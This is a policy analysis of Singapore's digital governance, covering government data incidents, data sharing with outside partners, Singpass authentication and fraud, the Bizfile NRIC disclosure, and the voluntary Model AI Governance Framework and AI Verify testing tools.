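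Continued use is weak evidence of trust, because during a pandemic people may carry a token they dislike to protect their parents or because they need it to enter a building. But Tiong's claim needs evidence too, since a loud reaction in the press could have come from a small part of the population. The government passed an urgent law, which suggests that it took the risk to public trust seriously at the time.

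Lau also argued that "the system worked as it should", because the government explained itself to Parliament and Parliament then restricted the police. The correction was quick, but it came only after a member of parliament happened to ask the right question. By then, people had been using TraceTogether while relying on a mistaken assurance.

### The 2019 review and the count of incidents

The government had reviewed its handling of data before TraceTogether. In 2019, the year after attackers stole patient records from the public healthcare group SingHealth, the Public Sector Data Security Review Committee made five main recommendations. The government turned these into 24 measures and had implemented all of them by 31 March 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Fifth Update on the Government's Personal Data Protection Efforts* (2024).

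Some of the measures reduce how much data anyone can steal or lose. Agencies must collect less data, keep it for less time, restrict who can download it, and protect it so that stolen copies are unusable. Other measures help agencies detect and respond to incidents, such as logging data transactions to spot suspicious activity and promptly telling people when an incident affects them significantly. The committee also wanted top managers to be accountable for data security, and the government to publish an update every year.

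Software now does some of this work. One tool automatically removes user accounts that officers no longer need, since intruders and former staff commonly use such accounts to gain access. Another hides the addresses of external recipients when an officer emails more than 30 of them. Officers can use a third tool, Cloak, to anonymise documents. By 2024 some 1,400 officers in 90 agencies had used it, and it had processed 20 million documents.

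The committee's measures assign supervision to other parts of the government. A Government Data Office analyses incidents, a committee of senior officials oversees data security, and a new unit promotes data security across agencies. None of the 24 measures creates a supervisor outside the executive.

The yearly updates give the public a count of government data incidents, which range from misaddressed emails to theft by hackers. The figures below come from The Straits Times' *Public sector data leaks total 108 last year, up from 75* (2021), the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Third update on the Government's personal data protection efforts* (2022) and the fifth update.

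| Financial year, starting in April | Reported incidents |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 75 |
| 2020 | 108 |
| 2021 | 178 |
| 2022 | 182 |
| 2023 | 201 |

The count rose by more than two and a half times in four years. The ministry attributes the latest increase to greater use of data as services went online, and says officers may also have become more aware of the need to report.

The second explanation is plausible because the count includes only reported incidents. If officers make 100 mistakes in a year and report 40, then after training make 90 and report 54, the published figure rises by more than a third even though they made fewer mistakes. The effect is probably strongest for small mistakes that an officer can easily keep quiet about, such as a misdirected email.

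The breakdown by severity fits that explanation. Medium-severity incidents fell from 46 in the 2022 financial year to 29 in 2023, and neither year had any incidents above medium severity, so low-severity incidents must have risen from 136 to 172. If security had simply got worse, medium-severity incidents would probably have risen too. But the government grades its own incidents, and "medium" already covers cases in which an agency suffers "difficult or undesirable consequences", according to The Straits Times. An outside auditor who checked a sample of agencies for unreported incidents could show how much of the increase came from better reporting.

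The ministry does not appear to have published a count for either of the two financial years since March 2024. The latest total therefore predates the best-known recent incident, the disclosure of NRIC numbers in December 2024.

A breach of Singapore Land Authority data shows that completing a checklist does not guarantee that data is protected. In July 2026, CNA's *Data of 70,000 people compromised in cybersecurity incident involving SLA's vendor IBM* reported that someone had gained unauthorised access to names, NRIC numbers and past property addresses in a testing environment that IBM managed for the authority, separate from its live systems.

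The authority had meant the test data to contain only invented or anonymised records. Murali Pillai (2026) told Parliament in *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law Mr Murali Pillai* that the data dated from 1998 and still contained real people's records despite periodic updates. Andre Low, an opposition member, asked when officials had last audited the testing environment. Pillai replied that the authority's two registration systems had regular audits, most recently in 2025, but did not say whether those audits included the test data.

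By then, more than two years had passed since the government recorded its measures on minimising data, improving audits and managing vendors as implemented. Agencies may well have followed them in most places. Officials overlooked the 1998 test data because they believed it was harmless, and an auditor working from a list of sensitive databases would have no reason to open it.

### Sharing data outside the government

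In January 2026 Parliament extended the Public Sector (Governance) Act to let agencies share data with outside partners, such as charities and community groups. The main argument was that legal uncertainty was limiting useful sharing. The social and family development ministry, for example, wanted to help charities support disabled people but gave them only those people's addresses, so charity workers had to ask families to explain the disability again. Asking for consent first does not solve this, because the charity has not yet found the people it would need to ask.

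Under the amended Act, a minister or senior official must approve each arrangement and specify the data, the recipient and the purpose. The partner must accept terms on security and deletion, and declare every year that it has complied. Lau told Parliament that agencies would not share data for a partner's commercial benefit. When Parliament passed the bill, the government had not yet set a date for these provisions to take effect, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners.

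Tiong supported the bill but wanted a public register of directions to share data with private bodies, listing what data those bodies receive, why and for how long. He also asked for a formal review within five years. He cited a 2022 Australian law that provides for both as a model. Lee Li Ying (2026), in *Bill on sharing of citizen data passed in Parliament*, reported that Yip Hon Weng also called for a register.

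Lau replied that a detailed list would be difficult to provide because partnerships change often and many are ad hoc, but that the government would reconsider the idea once it had more experience. This is not a strong objection, because each approval must already state the purpose, the data and the recipient, which is most of what Tiong wanted published. Officials could leave out a partner, such as a shelter for victims of violence, if naming it would endanger someone.

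Tiong also noticed a gap in the penalties. The PDPC can fine a company that misuses personal data, but if the company misuses other government data, such as confidential figures about its competitors, the new offences apply only to individuals. Lau answered that the government could enforce its contract with the company. That may be enough if the contract includes large penalties, but Parliament and the public would have to see the terms to know.

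### Who should supervise the agencies

The government defends having separate rules first by pointing to its services. About 99 per cent of its transactions with citizens and businesses are digital from start to finish, and eligible households receive vouchers and rebates without applying. Lau argued that these services depend on agencies sharing data, and that letting people opt out of sharing with partners would leave planners unaware of groups that need help. A law requiring consent for every new use of data would make many of these services slower or impossible.

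That is a good reason for different rules on sharing, at least for planning and automatic benefits. It is a weaker reason when an agency passes a named person's details to a charity, because someone who refuses that help mainly affects their own case, and planners could still count them in anonymised statistics.

The case for letting agencies share data also doesn't settle who should oversee the sharing. An agency could keep its power to share data without consent while an outside body inspected its records, investigated complaints and published its findings. Fining agencies would achieve less than fining companies, since the money would only move from one public account to another, but an outside body can do useful work without fines.

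The opposition's questions in January 2026 pointed towards an independent supervisor, although neither Tiong nor his party colleague He Ting Ru asked for one outright. In *Speech by He Ting Ru on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill* (2026), she asked who would check that a minister's direction was not too broad and what people could do if it was wrong. She wanted discretion over citizens' data to be "bounded, reviewable, and transparent", and asked how Parliament would stay informed.

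Lau answered that the existing seven purposes and data rules remained in force, and that a minister's approval was an extra safeguard. People with concerns can approach the agency or the partner, or report an incident to the government. These checks could prevent many careless decisions. They are less useful to someone who believes the minister approved too much, because that person has to complain to the side that made the decision. The person also has to find out about the sharing first, which is difficult without a register.

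Recent cases support He Ting Ru's concern. The land authority is investigating its own breach. After the NRIC disclosure, the government appointed a special panel. It found shortcomings at the companies registry and at MDDI, the ministry that normally investigates government data incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Report of the Review into the Public Disclosure of Full NRIC Numbers* (2025). The panel's findings show that the government can criticise itself in public, but ministers decide when to appoint a panel, and they are unlikely to do so unless an incident has already caused an outcry.

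A supervisor would compete for scarce skilled staff, and it could slow down urgent work if agencies had to wait for its approval. The government could reduce both problems by having the supervisor inspect arrangements afterwards instead of approving each one in advance, and focus on large or sensitive collections of data. The supervisor could start with police cameras and vehicle locations.

The PDPC already has investigators and experience with companies, so extending its powers to agencies would be the cheapest option. But it is one of MDDI's agencies, so the ministry would still be supervising itself unless the PDPC reported to Parliament and ministers could not remove its head at will. With that independence, the PDPC could examine a new system before launch and list every law that gives someone access to the data. Such a check on TraceTogether would very probably have identified the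 Criminal Procedure Code as one of those laws before Balakrishnan made his promise.

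## Singpass, the national digital identity

GovTech runs Singpass, which the government launched in 2003 as a username and password for its own websites. People now also use it to sign documents and share verified personal details when dealing with companies or public bodies. A bank can therefore rely on the government to confirm a customer's identity, but it may also unknowingly accept a thief who is using someone else's Singpass.

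### Enrolment and login

To enrol in Singpass, citizens and permanent residents register with their NRIC number and foreigners with an equivalent number, and the minimum age is 15, according to the Statelessness Encyclopedia Asia Pacific (2025), a research project on nationality rights. Singpass checks each applicant against the state's identity records. When the user installs the app, it can also scan the user's face and compare it with the government's picture, according to *Report on Digital Identities and Legal Transactions* (Sng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Singapore Academy of Law. After that, the phone itself serves as evidence of the user's identity. Singpass also sends a one-time code to the user's mobile number to check that the user has access to it.

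Since the middle of 2026 there have been four ways to log in, which GovTech's *Singpass Launches Passkeys* (2026) lists:

- The user scans a QR code on the website with the Singpass app, then confirms with a fingerprint or face on the phone.
- The user types a username and password, then a one-time code that arrives by text message.
- Singpass compares the user's face with government records.
- The user unlocks a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the phone.

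A phone's fingerprint or face check is weaker proof of identity than Singpass's face verification. The phone only checks that the user's fingerprint or face matches one registered on that device. If a man has added his daughter's fingerprint to his phone, she may be able to log in as him, and Singpass leaves it to him to prevent that. Face verification prevents this, but it requires the government to process a picture of the user's face. According to the Statelessness Encyclopedia, the government encrypts the biometric data it retains and deletes what it no longer needs, but does not specify a time limit for deletion.

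### Opening a bank account

Suppose a woman wants to open a savings account online. The bank needs to know who she is and needs details such as her address. The government already holds these details, and Myinfo, a service within Singpass, can supply them to the bank. The process below follows *Myinfo v4*, an older Singpass guide for developers, and the Singpass integration guide that replaced it.

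1. She chooses Singpass on the bank's website, which redirects her to a Singpass login page.
2. She logs in, for example by scanning the QR code and touching the phone's fingerprint reader.
3. Singpass shows her a page listing the details the bank has asked for, and she agrees to release them.
4. Singpass sends her back to the bank's website with a short code. The bank's server exchanges this code for an ID token, a message confirming who has logged in. The bank has to prove its own identity to get the token.
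5. The bank requests the details she agreed to release and uses them to fill in her application.

The bank never receives her password or fingerprint. Singpass also notifies her and keeps a record when the bank retrieves her data, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside Singapore's national digital identity journey*, a 2022 interview with Dominic Chan, GovTech's director for national digital identity.

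In January 2020, one of the lawyers who worked on the Academy of Law study opened an account with Standard Chartered entirely online in less than 30 minutes. Before Myinfo, she would have gone to a branch with her identity card and proof of her address, tax residence and mobile number. The bank limited some functions until it had made further checks, so the Singpass login alone did not give her full use of the account.

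### Scale and savings

Singpass has 5.5 million users and connects to more than 1,400 government agencies and private services, according to *Singpass passkey that turns cellphones into digital keys to counter scams* (Koh, 2026). GovTech's *Switch to passkeys for safer logins* reports over 41 million transactions a month. That is about seven per user, or roughly 490 million a year in total, compared with just over 170 million in 2020.

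Users need only one login for all these services. Siew (2021) recalls in *Overhauled and expanded, Singpass now critical to online and offline services* that many agencies preferred to run their own login systems before the government overhauled Singpass. Each agency had to build and secure its own login, and residents had to remember a separate password for each. Chan also pointed out that people could now update their address once for all their services.

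Computer Weekly reported that Myinfo had cut the time people spend on applications by up to 80 per cent, and that some businesses approved up to 15 per cent more applications because the data was better. These figures are best cases, and the average time saving could be much smaller. GovTech does not appear to have published an estimate of what agencies save by sharing one login.

One stolen Singpass login can open a person's tax account, health records and retirement savings. An outage can cut people off from all of them at once.

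### NRIC numbers as passwords

An identifier specifies a person, and an authenticator proves that the person is present or consents. On a block of flats, the name beside the doorbell is an identifier and the door key is an authenticator. Anyone may read the name, but knowing it should not be enough to get in.

An NRIC number is an identifier, and people have to give it to hospitals, phone companies and others who need to know exactly who they are dealing with. But some organisations began to accept it as proof of identity. MDDI's *Responsible Use of NRIC Numbers Across Public and Private Sectors* (2026) gives the example of a default password, "567A01Jan80", made from the last four characters of an NRIC number and a date of birth. A colleague who had seen the holder's identity card could open any document protected by that password.

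Many organisations also began showing only the last three digits and final letter of each number. This encouraged people to think of the full number as a secret, although the shortened version hides only four digits. Someone who can guess the holder's year of birth can often work out the hidden digits, and online tools make this easier. Shortened numbers are also poor identifiers, because some people share both a name and a partial number.

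In late 2022 officials began a review to stop both practices. They were right that an NRIC number should not work as a password. But while they were carrying out the new policy, another agency put full NRIC numbers on a public website.

### The Bizfile disclosure

Bizfile is the online portal of Singapore's company registry, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA). Anyone can search it for company directors and shareholders by name, then pay for a profile that includes the person's full NRIC number. On 9 December 2024, ACRA launched a new version that showed full numbers in the free search results instead of the partial numbers shown in the old one.

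The review panel's report, published by the Prime Minister's Office, traces the mistake to messages that ACRA and MDDI understood differently. In February 2024, ACRA wrote to the digital government office, which later became part of MDDI, to confirm its understanding that agencies should "unmask" NRIC numbers. The office did not correct the word, although it wanted agencies to stop using partial numbers, which they could also do by showing no number at all.

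In July, MDDI sent agencies a circular telling them to cease "any planned use of masked NRIC numbers", and gave new digital products as an example. MDDI meant uses that were new to an agency. ACRA was building a new portal, so it thought the instruction applied, even though the search function had existed since 2003. MDDI explained the circular in a briefing and an FAQ. Two ACRA officers attended the briefing, but nobody passed the explanations to the portal's project leads or to ACRA's senior leadership.

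ACRA then asked MDDI by email whether it needed to change the search results. MDDI replied that ACRA could keep partial numbers "for now" but should prepare for "eventual unmasking". ACRA took "for now" to refer to the old portal. MDDI would probably have noticed the problem immediately if ACRA had sent it a picture of the new search page.

ACRA's staff had worried about privacy, but they prioritised following what they thought was a central instruction. The government's internal rules required them to weigh openness about companies against making personal data too easy to obtain, and the panel found that they had not done so.

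The contractor had also failed to implement some security features properly, including a CAPTCHA, which tests whether a visitor is human. A security test before the launch had found no problems with the search function. GovTech discovered the gaps when it reviewed the portal after ACRA disabled the search, and concluded that people could have used scripts to collect data.

Users made more than 500,000 searches between 9 and 13 December, over 30 times the normal traffic, from an estimated 28,000 internet addresses. Most of the searches came on the last day, after the news broke. ACRA cannot say how many NRIC numbers people obtained, because it had not set up the portal to track individual searches. Complaints started on 12 December, and ACRA disabled the search function the following night. It restored it on 28 December without NRIC numbers in the results.

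The panel listed six shortcomings and found no deliberate wrongdoing. The head of the civil service chaired it, and its members included the top officials of MDDI and the finance ministry, both of which were involved in the incident. The panel nevertheless criticised MDDI and thought it should have started educating the public earlier. MDDI had planned to do this only after agencies had stopped using NRIC numbers as proof of identity, so the numbers appeared online while many people still thought they were secret and some companies still accepted them as passwords.

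By February 2026, government agencies had stopped using NRIC numbers for authentication. They are also phasing out partial numbers, and will use the full number where they need to identify someone accurately, as on a licence, and no number otherwise. Private organisations have until 31 December 2026 to stop using NRIC numbers for authentication. The PDPC will step up enforcement the next day, more than two years after the disclosure (PDPC, 2026). A company that kept authenticating people this way throughout left its customers exposed to anyone who had copied their numbers from Bizfile, since an NRIC number, unlike a password, is permanent.

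### Stolen and sold accounts

Singpass once relied on a password alone. Siew attributes a series of breaches in 2014 to the lack of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The government then overhauled the service and added a second factor, so a stolen password was no longer enough to log in.

Scammers responded by stealing the code as well. In the autumn of 2022 people received text messages from senders with names like "MySingpass", warning that their accounts would be deactivated. A link in the message led to a fake login page that asked for the password and then the one-time code. Victims lost more than S$21,000 in five days, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Men Arrested For Their Suspected Involvement In Phishing Scam Involving Singpass* (2022). Sng and colleagues add that criminals used some victims'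 accounts to sign up for bank accounts and credit cards. In 2023 malicious Android apps gave criminals remote access to victims' phones and to their bank and Singpass logins. Those victims lost over S$221,000, about half of it from their retirement savings.

Singpass now adds a face check when a transaction is high-risk or an account shows unusual activity. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that the check helps when a thief has phished a code or replaced the registered mobile number. The major retail banks announced in September 2024 that they would use the check for higher-risk steps, such as setting up the digital token used to approve payments.

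Passkeys deal with phishing more directly. The phone holds a private key and Singpass holds a matching public key, which it uses to verify each login. The passkey does not work on a fake website, and the user has no code to give away. About 800,000 iPhone users had created one by 9 September 2026, when GovTech extended passkeys to Android. GovTech plans to add desktop computers by the end of the year. However, Singpass still accepts passwords with text-message codes, so a scammer can still trick someone who has a passkey by building a fake page that asks for those instead.

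Koh reports that Singapore's losses from all types of phishing fell from S$30 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026. Passkeys cannot explain the fall, because GovTech announced them on the last day of that period.

None of these measures does much about people who sell their accounts. In April 2024 the Singapore Police Force (2024) investigated 78 people for giving up their Singpass credentials, some of them allegedly for S$10,000 each. In July 2025 the Singapore Police Force (2025) investigated another 15, whose credentials others had allegedly used to open bank accounts for scams. Victims reported losing more than S$890,000. Human Resources Online's *15 Singaporeans to be charged for allegedly providing their Singpass credentials* describes third parties who instead used credentials to set up shell companies and apply for foreign workers' passes.

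A face check stops a thief, but a seller can scan their own face. Authentication shows that the right person took part at that moment, but not who will control the new bank account afterwards. The same uncertainty arises when someone lets an AI agent use their login. To find sold accounts, investigators have to look for suspicious behaviour after the login. GovTech has a round-the-clock anti-fraud team for this, and the police can use its software for flagging unusual activity, according to The Star's *Singapore's GovTech steps up Singpass policing, with anti-fraud team on 24/7 e-patrol* (2025). This probably catches some criminals, but it also means monitoring how millions of honest people use their accounts.

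Some people give away control of their Singpass accounts without realising it. Between March and May 2026, the police received 26 reports from people who had lost control of their accounts after answering job advertisements (Singapore Police Force, *Five Persons Arrested For Fraudulently Obtaining Singpass Accounts*, 2026). In August, the police arrested two more men over a scheme that had compromised the accounts of citizens and work permit holders (Singapore Police Force, *Police & GovTech Intervention Dismantle Singpass Compromise Scheme*, 2026).

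### Who bears the loss

Under the Computer Misuse Act, courts can punish a person who sells a login, but the Act does not cover whether a victim must repay a loan that someone else took out in her name. Sng and colleagues found "little to no legislation" on what happens to transactions when someone uses a digital identity without permission.

The result therefore depends on the kind of transaction. Under ordinary contract law, a forged signature does not bind the person named, and a bank cannot charge a customer for a payment they never authorised. With registered land, an honest buyer who has paid usually keeps the property even if the seller had no right to it. Contracts can change some of these rules. Singpass's terms of use, which users cannot negotiate and few will have read, put the loss on the user when nobody else is at fault.

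Sng and colleagues would keep that default, provided users can get insurance. They argue that online transactions follow one another so quickly that cancelling one could disrupt many others. Victims could still shift the loss to a bank or GovTech by showing that it had failed in its duties. A second report will discuss what those duties should be.

Their argument works best for a later recipient, such as a shop that accepted stolen money in good faith. It is weaker for a bank that lent money to an impostor, because the bank can cancel the debt without undoing anyone else's purchase. The bank can also spread the loss across its customers and add checks to its application form, while the victim can do neither. Sng and colleagues acknowledge that other parties can often reduce the risk at much lower cost than users. Those parties have less reason to reduce it if they do not pay for failures.

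Insurance would not yet protect victims adequately. One personal policy in the study costs S$109 a year and covers up to S$25,000, which might be too little for someone who loses their retirement savings. Another pays at most S$750 for unauthorised transactions. A victim without insurance would have to prove what went wrong inside a bank or government system, usually without the expertise to investigate it. European payment law gives bank customers more protection, since a bank can recover fraud losses from a customer only by showing that the customer was grossly negligent.

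### Legal basis and people without an account

Parliament has not passed a law specifically for Singpass. According to the Statelessness Encyclopedia, the service operates under four general statutes: the National Registration Act, the Electronic Transactions Act, the Public Sector (Governance) Act and the Personal Data Protection Act, though the last exempts public agencies. GovTech's terms of use govern much of the rest. Australia, by contrast, passed a Digital ID Act in 2024. A similar law in Singapore could specify who is entitled to an account, how quickly GovTech must restore a stolen one and who pays for the damage.

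Singpass is not compulsory, but many online government services and some companies require it. Since June 2024 the online marketplace Carousell has made users verify their identity with Singpass before they list tickets or property, to reduce scams. In 2021 Siew warned of "mission creep", and thought banks had a good reason to use Singpass but a karaoke bar signing up members probably did not. Each company that insists on Singpass makes it harder to live without an account, even if its own reasons are sensible.

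The government runs training and in-person service points for people who find the technology difficult, and the app is available in English, Malay, Tamil and Chinese. A learner's guide from IMDA (2023) directs readers to their nearest SG Digital help centre. Physical identity cards remain valid for proving identity in person. This assistance is mostly for people who want to use Singpass and does less for those who refuse or cannot register.

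Some stateless people cannot register for Singpass. Singapore had about 853 stateless residents in December 2023. About three-quarters were permanent residents, who should be able to get an account. Around 204 held a Special Pass, which makes their stay legal, but the manpower ministry said in October 2024 that people with this pass do not have Singpass accounts. They therefore need another way to use services that require one.

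More than 97 per cent of citizens and permanent residents aged 15 and above use Singpass. As that share rises, fewer people use counters or paper forms, and agencies may be more tempted to save money by withdrawing them. A Singpass law could require agencies to keep an offline option for people who still need one.

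## The voluntary AI framework and its testing tools

Singapore has no general law on AI, just as it has no law specifically for Singpass. It relies on voluntary guidance and rules for particular sectors, as Chee (2026) explains in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* The main voluntary document is the Model AI Governance Framework, which gives organisations a method for deciding how closely a person should supervise an AI system. The method is sensible and fairly easy to follow, but organisations don't have to report whether they use it well, so it is hard to tell how many do.

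### The 2019 and 2020 editions

The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) aimed to turn ethical principles into practical advice. The PDPC adapted this first edition from a discussion paper it had issued in June 2018. A second edition followed in 2020, and the editions for generative AI and AI agents build on it.

PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) rests on two principles. Organisations should make AI-assisted decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and they should put people's safety and well-being first when they design and use AI. The PDPC accepts that nobody can achieve perfect fairness or transparency, so it asks organisations to get as close as they can. Its recommendations cover four areas:

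- internal governance, such as deciding who is responsible for each stage of a project
- the level of human involvement in decisions
- operations management, which includes choosing data and maintaining models
- communication with customers and other people the decisions affect

The second edition added examples from companies and advice on making systems robust and auditable. But it said an organisation should audit its algorithms only if a regulator requests this during a forensic investigation. The framework therefore does not provide for routine inspection by outsiders.

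It is also not intended for organisations whose ordinary office software gains AI features in an update, although many now acquire AI this way. It leaves legal liability to others and does not address catastrophic failure when attackers hit an organisation that depends heavily on AI. A company could therefore follow every recommendation and still be a single point of failure for its customers.

### Choosing the level of human involvement

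The framework describes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person approves. With a human over the loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can take control if something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts and no person can override it.

To choose between them, an organisation first decides what it wants the AI to achieve and identifies what harm a wrong decision could cause. It then estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be, which places the system in one of four boxes that combine low or high probability with low or high severity.

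PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants AI to recommend food to its customers. The possible harm is a recommendation that doesn't suit the customer. This harm is minor because the customer decides what to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop even if the AI's recommendations are often poor. The shop should still regularly review its decision to leave them out.

That result depends on how the shop defines harm. If it also sells wine, its software may learn to promote wine to people who are struggling to stop drinking. The customer still decides what to buy, but the harm is no longer trivial. A company that counts only irrelevant suggestions as harm will never find this problem by using the matrix.

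A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients by urgency would get a different answer. Suppose 300 patients arrive each day, 2 per cent of them have a life-threatening condition, and the tool wrongly rates 5 per cent of those as able to wait. The chance of such an error is one in a thousand per patient, but the tool would make about two a week. Some of those patients could die, so the tool belongs in the box for low probability and high severity.

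The matrix does not prescribe a level of human involvement for that box, but the framework's other advice helps. It tells organisations to consider whether harm is reversible, and its example of a human in the loop is a doctor's diagnosis. The hospital should probably have a nurse confirm at least every rating that would make a patient wait, since wrongly making a patient wait is the dangerous mistake. Supervision from a distance would be weaker, because the nurse would have to spot the one wrong rating in the queue.

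Even a nurse who reviews the tool's ratings may miss the error. If the tool tells 200 patients a day to wait, the nurse will see more than 600 correct ratings for each dangerous one, and automation bias will make it tempting to approve them all. PDPC recommends that the AI supply the factors behind its advice and the weight it gave to each, which the nurse can then check. The hospital could also mix in a few test cases with known answers to see how many errors its nurses catch.

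The method works less well where people cannot keep up with the system. The framework notes that approving each decision is unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in a driverless car, and both can do serious damage. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control or, if that is impossible, that the system shut down safely. This is good advice, but it means these systems must rely on engineering for the safety that human approval provides elsewhere.

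Firms also use the matrix to score the harm from a decision about one person or organisation at a time. The PDPC recognises that some harms arise only from many decisions combined, and gives the example of a popular stock-picking algorithm that makes the market more volatile by leading many investors to make the same trade. Each recommendation might look harmless to the firm that scores it. Someone would have to look across firms to see the risk, and the framework doesn't give anyone that job.

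### The 2024 edition for generative AI

In 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, published a generative AI edition of the framework. This edition has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good.

Content provenance means letting people find out where a picture or text came from, for example through a digital watermark. Incident reporting is the most useful addition for oversight. The 2020 edition mostly calls for an organisation to monitor its own systems and report problems to its own managers, so other organisations using the same model don't learn about them. But reporting under the 2024 edition is voluntary too.

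### The self-assessment guide and AI Verify

The simplest tool is a self-assessment questionnaire that IMDA and the PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum. PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* covers the purpose of an organisation's AI and then the four areas of the framework, with questions and industry examples. It has fourteen pages on operations management and two on human involvement.

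AI Verify, which IMDA and the PDPC launched in 2022, combines software tests with a checklist of processes. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, the user supplies the model as a saved file, along with datasets and settings for each test. The software uses black-box testing to assess fairness, explainability and robustness, examining what the model produces from given inputs without analysing its internal workings.

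Suppose a bank tests a model that approves loans. The bank supplies records of past applicants, including which of them repaid, and uses the software to compare men with women. The fairness test might find that the model approves 90 per cent of the men who repaid but only 75 per cent of the women who did. An explainability test would look for the factors that most influenced the decisions, and a robustness test would check whether small changes to the inputs alter the results.

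The bank then gets a report with charts that it can show to its managers and business partners. The toolkit has no pass mark (AI Verify Foundation, 2023), so the report would not show whether a gap of 15 percentage points is acceptable. There is a good reason to leave out a pass mark, since an acceptable gap may depend on the product and the sample size. But without one, a customer learns very little from the phrase "tested with AI Verify" unless the bank publishes the results.

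The checklist covers what software cannot measure. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* breaks each principle into outcomes, processes and evidence. For human oversight, a company might state that staff can overrule the AI, describe how it trains them to do so, and attach the training records. The law firm Pinsent Masons found that an early version used both technical tests and the checklist for three of its eight principles. AI Verify Foundation now lists eleven principles, including human agency and oversight, but the toolkit's technical tests still cover only three.

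A document can prove that a company has a procedure for overruling its AI, but not that a tired employee follows it. This gap is important for anyone hoping to use AI Verify on more autonomous systems. To check this, an assessor would have to watch people work, or examine how often they disagreed with the AI and whether they were right.

The toolkit also tests only some kinds of model. In 2023 it supported models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, but could not test generative AI. The current version is still for what the AI Verify Foundation calls traditional AI (*AI Verify Testing Toolkit*). Generative AI has its own process checklist, and AI Verify Foundation (2024) describes a separate tool for applications built on large language models. That tool runs standard sets of questions to measure safety and ability, and automates red-teaming, in which a tester tries to provoke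 the system into harmful or unintended answers.

IMDA's Starter Kit gives further guidance on testing these applications. It is for companies that build a product, such as a customer-service chatbot, on someone else's model and need to know whether the finished product is safe and reliable. Testing the underlying model is not enough, because a model that performs well in its developer's tests may still invent a refund policy when a shop connects it to badly organised documents. The draft that IMDA released for consultation in 2025 covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and prompts that trick the application into ignoring its instructions.

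An agent needs further tests because it can give a good answer and still take the wrong action. MDDI said in January 2026 that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents, based on the Starter Kit. In April, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency that supports businesses, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). A common standard would let buyers compare products tested by different firms.

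Companies can hire an outside firm to test their AI instead of testing it themselves. The AI Verify Foundation accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time after reviewing their technical ability and reliability. Accreditation should improve the quality of the tests, but each company still decides whether to commission a test and whether anyone else sees the results.

### Evidence of use

S Iswaran, then minister for communications and information, wrote in the 2020 edition that he was heartened by the diversity of organisations that had adopted its practices, but he did not say how many had. The edition describes a few of them in detail, and some clearly put thought into the problem.

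Mastercard scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends only the high-risk ones to a council that includes its heads of data, privacy and information security. Suade Labs, which sells software that helps banks comply with regulations, keeps a human in the loop because interpreting its results takes expertise and a mistake could be expensive. Computer Weekly reported that the Singaporean bank DBS also considered the harm matrix for a model that detects money laundering, and chose to put a human over the loop.

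These cases show that large companies and specialist firms can apply the method. They are weak evidence that the framework changed anything, because Mastercard might well have set up its council without it. The government also chose the examples and had little reason to include a company that tried the method and gave up.

The evidence for the toolkit has the same weakness. On the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* page, the company X0PA praises the software's "clear and actionable insights" on bias but does not say what the tests found in its own product or whether it fixed anything.

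None of this material measures whether the framework made any company's AI safer or fairer. A useful study would compare similar companies before and after some of them adopted it, on outcomes such as wrongful rejections, complaints, or how often staff corrected the AI. Even a count of users would need care, since a company can download a toolkit in a few minutes without doing the months of work that fixing a biased model may take.

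In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou, a member of parliament, asked how the government would audit AI models for compliance with the framework. MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework itself and to AI Verify, and said that testing standards were still developing. It did not describe any audit, which suggests that the ministry may not have a systematic way of finding out who follows the framework.

### Arguments for and against voluntary guidance

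The best argument for voluntary guidance is that officials can change it quickly. The PDPC revised its first edition within a year, and IMDA issued guidance on agents in January 2026, while companies were still working out how to use agents. If Parliament had made the 2020 edition law, companies might now be following rules written mainly for systems that make predictions, and officials would need a new bill to correct those rules.

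Guidance can also help regulators learn what works before they make it compulsory, since firms may speak more openly when they don't risk a fine. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in July that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give agencies useful feedback for later policy.

However, officials learn only what companies choose to tell them. When MDDI launched the agent edition, it invited case studies that show how organisations can use agents responsibly. A company whose agent has paid the wrong supplier has no obvious reason to report the mistake. The companies that volunteer are also likely to be the more careful ones, so officials may get an encouraging picture of AI use and miss the worst problems.

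Companies have some incentive to follow the framework. The PDPC says adopting it helps an organisation demonstrate responsible handling of data, which could be useful if the regulator investigates. That incentive is strongest for well-known companies that expect scrutiny. A small firm that sells cheap screening software may assume it won't be scrutinised.

The government responds that existing laws already cover many AI risks. For example, employers that use AI to choose staff will still have to meet the fair-hiring requirements of the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act. This is true, and relying on existing laws avoids separate rules for human and automated discrimination. But rejected applicants can use that law only if they suspect that something went wrong, and the framework cannot force employers to disclose that software did the initial screening.

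The EU has chosen binding rules for this kind of case. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, classifies tools that sort job applications as high-risk. Chee reports that from late 2027, high-risk systems must log their activity so that people can trace their results, and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A Singaporean developer can choose whether to keep such logs for customers at home but will have to keep them to sell the same product in the EU.

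The EU's experience also supports some of Singapore's worries about legislating. Lawmakers have already postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU on amending the Act warns against overlapping supervision and inconsistent interpretations where the Act applies alongside national and sector laws. Singapore avoids some of that confusion by leaving banks to the financial regulator and hospitals to the health ministry.

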